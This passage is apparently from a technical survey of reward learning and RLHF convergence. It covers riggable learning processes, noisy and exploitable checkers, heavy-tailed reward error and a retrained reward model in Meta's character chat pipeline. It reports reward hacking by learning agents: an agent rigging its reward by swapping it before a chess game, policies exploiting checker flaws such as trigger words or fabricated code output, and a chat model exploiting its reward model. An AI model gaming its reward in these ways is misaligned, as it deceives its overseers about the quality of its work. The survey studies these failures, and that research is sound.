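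Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is false, but every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward after every complete history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. For the second row of the table, for example, we can build this counterpart by using an equal mixture of the two rewards when the parents would disagree. When both would say "banker", we use 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, and we swap the weights when both would say "doctor". If one parent says "banker", the average over the other parent's possible answers is still the banker reward.

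An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. With or without the swap, the reward function has a probability of one half of rewarding a white win and one half of rewarding a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

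Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world, where reaching the money or the stethoscope paid the banker or doctor reward and every move cost 0.1. They compared a standard agent with one whose reward was the answer it would have received under a default policy of going straight to the mother. This counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The table measures both agents by the mother's answer:

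| Parents' answers | Behaviour of the standard agent | Value it expects | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

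In the second row, the agent remains formally uncertain between the two rewards, so it can count half of the 10 from the banker reward. It doesn't ask which reward is correct because it predicts that asking would settle the question in favour of the doctor reward.

Refitting a reward model is close to uninfluenceable if the model can represent r*, the raters' standards stay fixed, and there are many comparisons covering all answers. The fitted reward is then the same whichever policy produced the data. These conditions fail if the model is misspecified, as in the example with rewards of 1 and −5, or if the policy can persuade the raters. Ordinary policy gradients give no direct credit for changing a later reward, but an algorithm that follows the total gradient does. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so much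 of the design must be settled in advance to avoid the problem.

### A model that supplies its own reward

In self-rewarding training, the policy also supplies the reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a guarantee for a version in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model:

r̂(s, a) = log π_t(a | s)

Each round also uses the current model as the reference policy. With temperature τ, the closed-form optimum is therefore proportional to π_t raised to the power 1 + 1/τ, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, exact updates at τ = 1 raise the first answer's probability to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

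The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. With n samples per round and T rounds, the bound is of order

1/(mδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the average of one over the initial model's probability for its top answer. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives its top answer on any prompt, and m is the smallest log-probability gap between the top two answers. The theorem assumes that c and m are positive throughout the run, that the model class contains each regularised optimum, and that the temperature is at most of order 1/√n.

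A starting model with low confidence on even one prompt still weakens the bound after any number of rounds, although Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. They emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But c includes the starting model, so κ₀ never exceeds 1/c, and the shrinking term is never larger than the one that remains.

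Long answers make c very small. If the model gives each token of its best 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and 1/√c is about 194. If we take δ = 0.5 and m = 1 and ignore constants and logarithms, a bound of 10% requires about 15 million samples per round.

The theorem guarantees that the final model is confident in its top answer, but does not involve the true reward. That confidence improves quality only if the model's likelihoods already favour good answers. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which likelihood-based rewards worked well on reasoning tasks, but their theorem does not assume or prove this condition.

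### Training one model to write and judge code

A model can also learn to judge answers while an outside test supplies the policy's reward. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tried this in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a language model for programming. In both arms of the main experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its programs passed unit tests. In one arm, they also trained the same added weights to choose the better of two programs and to repair failing ones.

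The learned judgements never entered the policy's reward, so the experiment doesn't test the feedback loop in iterative RLHF. It tests whether learning both tasks with shared weights helps or harms the policy. The results after five iterations, with HumanEval as a separate set of programming problems, were:

| Measure | Unit tests only | With judging and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs that passed | 67.2% | 65.7% |
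| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average trained tokens per program | About 180 | 95 |

The original model also solved 79.6% of the HumanEval problems. The model with judging and repair moved about 34 times as far from the original in KL divergence, despite a stronger KL penalty. One iteration later, its training pass rate had risen to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still 77.4%. It also got no better at repairing programs, fixing 3 of 36 failing programs at the end, compared with 4 of 34 before training.

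The difference of 2.6 percentage points on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems, with one random seed, so it could be chance. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, but its cause is uncertain because the second arm took more optimisation steps, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not run a comparison with equal numbers of steps. They also gave repair 20 times the weight of judging, so the experiment is better evidence about training on repairs than about learning a reward. They suggest using separate added weights for the policy and the other tasks, but did not test this.

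## Optimising a reward that stays wrong

More data removes reward error only if the feedback is right on average and the reward model can represent what people want. Otherwise some error remains however long training runs. For example, a unit test that misses a bug will miss it every time the test runs. The policy may still improve under such a reward, but how much and how quickly depends on which answers the errors affect.

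### A noisy pass/fail checker

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with an automatic checker instead of a reward model. The checker compares an answer with a key or runs unit tests, then gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a checker that makes random mistakes. It passes a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Their difference is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, which is unrelated to the policy value J(π; r).

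The analysis covers group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt. It scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let p be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. The checker then passes an answer with probability q = TPR − Jp, so the standard deviation of the reward is

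sd(p) = √( q(1 − q) )

After scaling, the average score of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/sd(p). Now write p as the logistic function of a parameter z. The expected policy gradient for z is −p(1−p) · J/sd(p), and p changes by p(1−p) per unit change in z. With step size α, the two factors combine to give

dp/dt = −α · J/sd(p) · [ p(1−p) ]²

Apart from the minus sign, every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall.

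Suppose the checker has 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, so J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. When the wrong-answer probability p is small, sd(p) is close to √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46, and the equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −α · (0.5/0.46) · p², so p falls as 0.92/(αt). With a perfect checker, sd(p) is √(p(1−p)), which shrinks along with p and speeds up the last stage of learning, so p falls as 4/(αt)².

Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but they don't account for the difference in sd(p). Starting from p = 50%, reaching 1% takes αt ≈ 20 with the perfect checker and about 100 with the noisy one. Reaching 0.01% takes about 200 and 9,200 respectively. False negatives slow the later stage of training because the noisy checker still rejects 30% of answers when all of them are right. A checker with 50% false positives and no false negatives also has J = 0.5, but with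 it p falls like 8/(αt)².

A KL penalty changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with a penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the reference policy. If the reference policy is wrong half the time and the penalty's weight is α/20, training ends with 3% wrong answers with the perfect checker and 11% with the noisy one.

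### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random, at fixed rates, and averaged five runs for each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt before training. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

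| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The theory predicts that, without a penalty, noisy and perfect checkers lead to the same final accuracy, but the runs are too short to show whether they do.

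Rad and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rows with J = 0.3 to the rates at small p. But by those rates the checker without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The equation does explain the result when applied to the start of training, when about 87% of answers were wrong. There, sd(p) is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

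Other experiments fit the rule less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and their effects. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, although the rule predicts no systematic change. Researchers disagree about the cause of this gain. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, and another is that the algorithm's limit on step sizes amplified the model's existing tendencies.

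### Errors the policy can exploit

The equation for p assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) study systematic errors, which depend on the answer's content. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was correct except for one deliberate flaw at a time.

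When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format, and training only slowed. Flaws that passed wrong answers did more damage. In one experiment, the checker passed every answer containing "Certainly", and in another, every answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

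Neither flawed checker ever rejected a right answer, so TPR was 1 and J could not be negative. The random-error model therefore predicts no collapse, but it is wrong here because it treats all wrong answers alike. A wrong answer with the trigger word gets the same reward as a right one, and GRPO favours whichever equally rewarded answer is already most likely. Suppose a policy starts with one right answer at 5%, one wrong answer with the trigger at 10%, and many other wrong answers. J is initially about 0.89, but the triggered answer becomes increasingly likely relative to the right one and eventually dominates.

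The two words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can begin an answer with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. Once every answer contains the word, all of them pass, J is zero, and learning stops at a plateau. With "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output instead of working through the problem correctly.

The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found one flaw that caused collapse when it accepted wrong answers asymmetrically around the true value. The symmetric version had a strictly higher error rate but caused only a plateau. Gupta and Joshi report that a trigger that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting.

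Policies also exploit flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as the judge, in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In the arithmetic experiments, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when a correct checker replaced the flawed one at every tenth step, but preventing collapse took a correct checker at every second step. Gupta and Joshi know of no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

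### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can limit exploitation, but the earlier bounds for it assume that rewards lie in a fixed range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop that assumption and write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. How well the penalty limits exploitation then depends on how quickly the probability of an error larger than t falls as t grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−kt) with k > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

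Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed, with a finite average, on the reference policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as small as we like. The proof constructs one by raising the total probability of answers with r̂ > t to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down all the others equally. Each of the favoured answers has a learned reward above t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

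(c/t) · log( 1/P(r̂ > t) )

where P is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, let P(r̂ > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 10,000. The reference policy gives an answer above t once in a trillion, and the new policy does so once in a thousand. The average learned reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003. With an exponential tail, P(r̂ > t) = exp(−t), the same construction has a divergence close to 10 however large t is.

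The true reward barely changes, because 999 answers in 1,000 come from almost the same distribution as before. The rare answers could change it much only if their true reward were enormous, which a light-tailed true reward rules out. The KL-regularised objective has no maximum at any temperature, because the learned reward can grow without limit at almost no KL penalty.

This shows that bad policies with a high objective exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Training that starts from the reference policy would need about a trillion samples to produce one of the answers in the example. Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range also removes the problem, though Kwa and colleagues note that this is unsuitable when extreme values are real, as with a trader's profits.

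### When weaker penalties help

Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. In the closed-form optimum, the weight on each answer splits into two factors:

exp( r̂/τ ) = exp( r*/τ ) · exp( error/τ )

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor does not affect the distribution of r*. The policy then earns the same true reward as one trained on r* at the same temperature, but moves further from the reference policy. Lowering τ raises the true reward, without limit if r* has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but it holds only if the tails are lighter than every exponential. With an exponential tail, the objective has no maximum once τ is low enough.

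Suppose r* and the error are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's answers, with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At τ = 0.5, the optimal policy has an average true reward of 2, with or without the error. The error raises the KL divergence from 2 to 10.

Independence is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, r* is again normal with standard deviation 1. Answers with r* between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have none. The highest learned rewards then nearly always come from large errors on middling answers. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling answers, strict selection favours those with r* near 1.)

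Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise Starling's average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

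These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they are measurements of the learned reward, not of its error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Errors in real reward models are also probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

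Stopping training early can also limit the damage. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the angle between the learned and true rewards. A policy's discounted visits to each state and action form a vector, and the policy's value is the dot product of this vector with the rewards. We first remove from each reward any part that adds the same amount to every policy's value, such as a constant, and then measure the angle. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

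Suppose a training step moves the policy's vector in a direction at angle φ to the learned reward, and the true reward is within angle θ of the learned one. In the worst case, the step is at angle φ + θ to the true reward. It therefore cannot lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, which means that cos φ ≥ sin θ. The learned reward gained per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of r̂, so the rule is to stop as soon as

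(gain in learned reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖r̂‖

Take a single prompt with three answers:

| Answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.8 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The angle between these rewards is about 22°, so sin θ ≈ 0.37. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent on the learned reward first moves probability from answer c to the other two, until a has 56% and b has 44%. This raises the true reward from 0.6 to 0.89. The next step would move probability from b to a, but its cos φ ≈ 0.19 is less than sin θ, so the rule stops training. Without the rule, training would continue until the policy always gave answer a, and the true reward would fall to 0.8.

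The rule stops training too early when the learned reward is closer to the true reward than the bound on the angle guarantees. If the learned rewards in the table were exactly right, stopping would leave the policy at 0.91 instead of 1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best stopping point on a training path for the worst true reward within the bound, provided the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent.

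They tested it on small problems with known rewards, such as grid worlds and randomly generated environments. Training on an imperfect reward made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Most runs had no fall to prevent, so the rule suits problems where a fall would be very harmful. It also needs a reliable upper bound on θ. If the bound is too low, the policy can do as badly as it would without the rule.

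### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even if a learned reward ranks every answer correctly, a policy trained on it may improve too slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low variance in the learned reward over the current policy's answers. If the likely answers all have nearly the same learned reward, the policy gradient is close to zero.

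Their main theorem covers any language model that picks tokens with a softmax and is trained by exact gradient ascent with very small steps. The average reward, whether true or learned, takes time at least of order variance^(−1/3) to rise by a fixed amount, where the variance is the average at the start of training.

For example, if two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0 but learned rewards of 0.001 and 0, the learned reward ranks them correctly. The gradient is a thousandth as large as under the true reward, so training without a KL penalty takes 1,000 times as long. The reward variance is a millionth as large, and the theorem guarantees a slowdown of order 100 for that reduction. Multiplying the learned rewards by 1,000 would fix this case, but with a KL penalty it would also be equivalent to dividing the temperature by 1,000.

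A second theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good answer and misranks nearly all the others. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

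In experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with six reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. One of the six ranked answers perfectly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. The other five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

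After one pass through the data, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence of a general rule, because there were only six models and one was designed to combine high accuracy with low variance. For roughly the first two passes, training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

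### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors slow training down. They study a log-linear policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the features of different answers are orthogonal and of length 1, the parameter for each answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · ( r̂(y) − average r̂ under π )

An error in the reward is usually harmless in two cases. In the first, the wrong reward is still below the policy's average reward, so the answer loses probability anyway. This does harm only if the answer is one of the best. In the second, the policy rarely gives the answer, so the factor π(y) keeps the error's influence small.

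The guarantee for rare answers holds only for a limited training time T, because the allowed probability shrinks like exp(−10T). Answer B from the earlier sections has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward error of 0.8. The theorem guarantees that this error shifts at most 10% of the policy's probability, but only up to T ≈ 0.78. Training to the optimum takes far longer, and by then the policy may always give B.

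Errors in the reward can help when a mediocre answer would otherwise slow the policy's progress towards the best one. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and the rest have reward −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre answer's parameter initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy can end up with almost all its probability on the mediocre answer, and its gradient then nearly vanishes. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 prevents this.

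Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability p₀ goes to zero. Training on the true reward takes time at least of order p₀^(−14/13), while training with the helpful error takes time at most of order p₀^(−1). The ratio of these bounds grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only about 3 when p₀ is one in a million.

The same mechanism makes some small errors in the learned reward harmful. A bad answer with an above-average learned reward can slow training, even if the best answer has a higher learned reward and the final policy would therefore be right.

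The analysis is also relevant to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at first, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

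Shang and colleagues then used their categories to improve the usual accuracy score for reward models. Their version doesn't count a ranking mistake if the wrongly favoured answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the scores with the resulting gains in true reward. The new score usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

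## Checking a training run against a theorem

A convergence theorem covers a training run only if the run satisfies its assumptions, and few language-model runs satisfy all of them. An audit can show which ones fail and how much of the conclusion survives:

1. State the target: what converges, under which reward, and for which policy in the run.
2. List the assumptions, including those in the definitions and the pseudocode.
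3. Mark each one as enforceable by design, measurable or untestable.
4. Find where the proof uses each assumption that fails.
5. Put the run's own numbers into the bound.

### Sorting the assumptions

| Assumption | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Untestable, though data can refute it | Look for choices that no reward function would predict |
| Coverage | By design if the developer controls sampling, otherwise partly measurable | Compare the probabilities of sampled answers under the policy and the data source |
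| Exact optimisation | Measurable on sampled answers | Compare the policy with the closed-form optimum |
| Step sizes | By design | Read the training schedule |
| Projections | By design | Confirm that the code projects the parameters, and count how often |
| Local curvature | Measurable at checkpoints, untestable over a whole region | Compute gradients and Hessian eigenvalues |
| Stable human feedback | Measurable | Ask raters to judge the same pairs again in later rounds |

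Comparisons can show that no reward function fits the raters' preferences, although no finite data set can show that a reward class contains r*. For example, if raters prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer a to c 88% of the time. If they choose a over c in only 73% of several hundred comparisons, the model is wrong no matter which reward class is used.

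For exact optimisation, the closed form supplies a test. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the quantity

r̂(s, a) − τ log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) )

is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and τ is 1. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and the quantity is 0.62 for both. If training has pushed the policy to 90%, the values are 0.41 and 1.61, so it has gone too far. Sampling from the trained policy can miss answers that it has stopped giving, so some of the sampled answers should come from the reference policy.

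Curvature is harder to check. If a checkpoint has a squared gradient norm of 0.0002 and a value 0.1 below the best known policy's, the PL constant is at most 0.001. More checkpoints can lower this upper bound, but they can't prove that the constant is positive everywhere. Even smooth policies can violate the PL condition.

Checking the conditions on step sizes and projections only requires reading the code. For example, Borkar's theorem excludes constant learning rates. Limiting the size of each update is not a projection, because the parameters can still drift any distance over many steps.

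### Which assumptions the conclusion needs

The regret theorem of Wang and colleagues for greedy sampling with scored answers shows how to trace an assumption through a proof:

| Part of the proof | Assumptions it uses |
|---|---|
| Regret in each round is at most 1/τ times a mean squared reward error | The policy is the exact optimum for r̂ |
| The squared errors on all earlier policies' answers have a bounded total | Realizability, independent prompts from a fixed distribution, stable feedback |
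| Small errors on earlier policies' answers imply small errors for the next policy | Exact optima, a fixed reference policy and temperature, rewards between 0 and 1 |

The bound on total squared error holds for any sequence of data-collecting policies. So if policy training is inexact, the learned reward is still accurate on average for the answers those policies gave, but the regret bound no longer follows.

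The table omits step sizes, projections and curvature because the theorem assumes an exact optimum in every round. They matter for a separate proof that gradient training comes close to that optimum.

When a training run violates one theorem's assumption, another theorem may still apply. If raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward function describes their choices, but Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for arbitrary preference probabilities. The target is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference, each with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' bound for this case contains exp(3/τ) instead of exp(2/τ).

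The last step of the audit, putting numbers into the bound, can show that a valid theorem guarantees nothing useful for a given run. With a million candidate rewards, a million rounds, a 1% chance of failure and the constants in Wang and colleagues' proof, the bound on mean squared error at τ = 1 takes about 32,000 rounds to fall below 1, the largest possible error. At τ = 0.1, it would take trillions of rounds. The algorithm may still work when the bound is vacuous. In their simulations with three prompts and three answers, greedy sampling had lower regret than optimism at strong and moderate penalties, and higher regret only at weak ones.

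### A pipeline that retrains its reward model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, annotators compared replies, and the developers retrained a Bradley–Terry reward model on all the comparisons so far. They then trained the next version from Llama 3.1 70B with supervised learning, DPO and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

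Wu and colleagues proved the closest theorem, for Bradley–Terry comparisons, and Wang and colleagues later sharpened it. The algorithm it analyses also refits the reward to all past labels without an exploration bonus. The theorem bounds regularised regret under r*, the reward behind the annotators' choices. Meta's target was engagement, meaning how often people use the product and how much they use it when they do, so even a perfect guarantee for the annotators' reward would not cover it.

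The assumptions compare as follows:

| The theorem assumes | Meta's pipeline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts from a fixed distribution | Recent conversations, which contain replies from deployed versions | Fails |
| Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy | Answers from a pool of models, or rewritten with expert-designed prompts | Fails, but may be repairable |
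| Raters' standards stay fixed | Mostly consistent guidelines, with some changes | Partly fails |
| Reward class contains r*, with values between 0 and 1 | A neural network whose scores have no fixed range | Untestable; no limit on probability ratios |
| Fixed reference policy | A moving average of training checkpoints | Fails |
| Exact optimum in every round | Several training stages, then a choice among checkpoints | Fails |

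The source of the pairs is the easiest problem to fix. Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed data allows pairs from other sources, but the number of comparisons it requires grows with a coverage coefficient for pairs. If an answer appears in the data half as often as the reference policy gives it, in both positions of the pair, the coefficient is at least 4, and the theorem requires at least four times as many comparisons.

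The moving reference policy weakens the guarantee more, because the proof requires all the policies to stay within a fixed factor of one another. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, training against a fixed reference policy produces a policy that gives the better answer 73% of the time. If we replace the reference policy with the trained policy after each round, this rises to 88% in the second round and 95% in the third, and the penalty eventually has no effect. Errors in r̂ compound in the same way. Using a moving average as the reference policy slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

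The prompts also depended on earlier policies, and this mattered in practice. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a test on users, the first model had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among active users.

In another experiment, the developers hid emoji from the reward model, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. With a fixed reference policy, the exact optimum for a reward that ignores emoji would use emoji as the reference policy does for the same wording. The increase must therefore come from changes in wording, the moving reference policy or inexact optimisation. Nie and colleagues attribute it to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

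The feedback for later policies changed partly in response to earlier ones. After version 12 used too many emoji, the developers adjusted the annotation guidelines and the data.

### How the reward model did on new comparisons

Nie and colleagues also report the reward model's accuracy on each new batch of comparisons, before and after adding that batch to its training data. In the static task, annotators judged the last replies in finished conversations. In the interactive task, they chatted with the character themselves:

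| New batch (2024) | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On the next batch of interactive chats, the existing reward model did little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Retraining fixed much of this, but only after the developers had collected the new labels. The batches may also differ in ways unrelated to the policy, such as the mix of tasks.

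Disagreement among annotators makes these measurements harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on pairs with one randomly chosen label, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed. Noisy labels can therefore hide an improvement. But unanimous pairs are probably easier, so accuracy on them overstates accuracy on typical pairs.

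Version 12 shows what can happen when a policy exploits the reward model. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. When Meta tested version 12 on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers have since tried to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, a threshold based on their experience with these versions rather than on a theorem.

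Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. These tests measure the target directly, so they are better evidence than a theorem whose assumptions fail. But they don't bound the next version's performance, and version 12 immediately followed one that had raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

### Reward error on the policy's own answers

Researchers can measure reward error during training when the tasks have known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The reward was a 26-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted two calibration parameters to answers from four other models, then froze the judge. During each run, they compared the judge's scores with the answer key on all 25,600 answers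 the policy produced.

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy after grouping answers with similar scores. The comparison judge used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from the next-token predictions:

| Measure on the policy's own answers | Calibrated judge | Next-token judge |
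|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Mean squared error | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean squared error in the table is the MSE in the earlier bounds, measured under the policy in training. The direction of the error also matters, because the central inequality counts only overrating on these answers. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge did not overrate that policy's answers on average. Measuring how much the judge underrates a better policy's answers requires answers from a source other than the policy in training, such as worked solutions.

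Good calibration is also not enough for learning. A judge that scored every answer with the average accuracy would have no calibration error, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

With the calibrated judge, accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% from training on the answer key. It rose to 75.5% with the next-token judge and 72.8% with random rewards. The difference between the two judges was within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy.

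Calibration was worse in a second experiment, on problems that the original model usually failed. The judge overrated the policy's answers on average, giving them a mean probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. It also underrated many correct answers, giving only 65% of them a probability above one half. Training with the judge still raised test accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

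These results come from one random seed and at most 100 training steps, with a judge that the authors' company built. The judge also stayed frozen, so the study doesn't test whether a reward model remains calibrated when developers refit it between rounds.

### Divergence and over-optimisation curves

Most language-model tasks have no set of correct answers to check outputs against. Researchers can still study over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of human labellers, training a small one on its labels, and plotting both rewards against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this method in 2022. Typically, the small model's reward keeps rising as the divergence grows, while the large model's reward rises and then falls.

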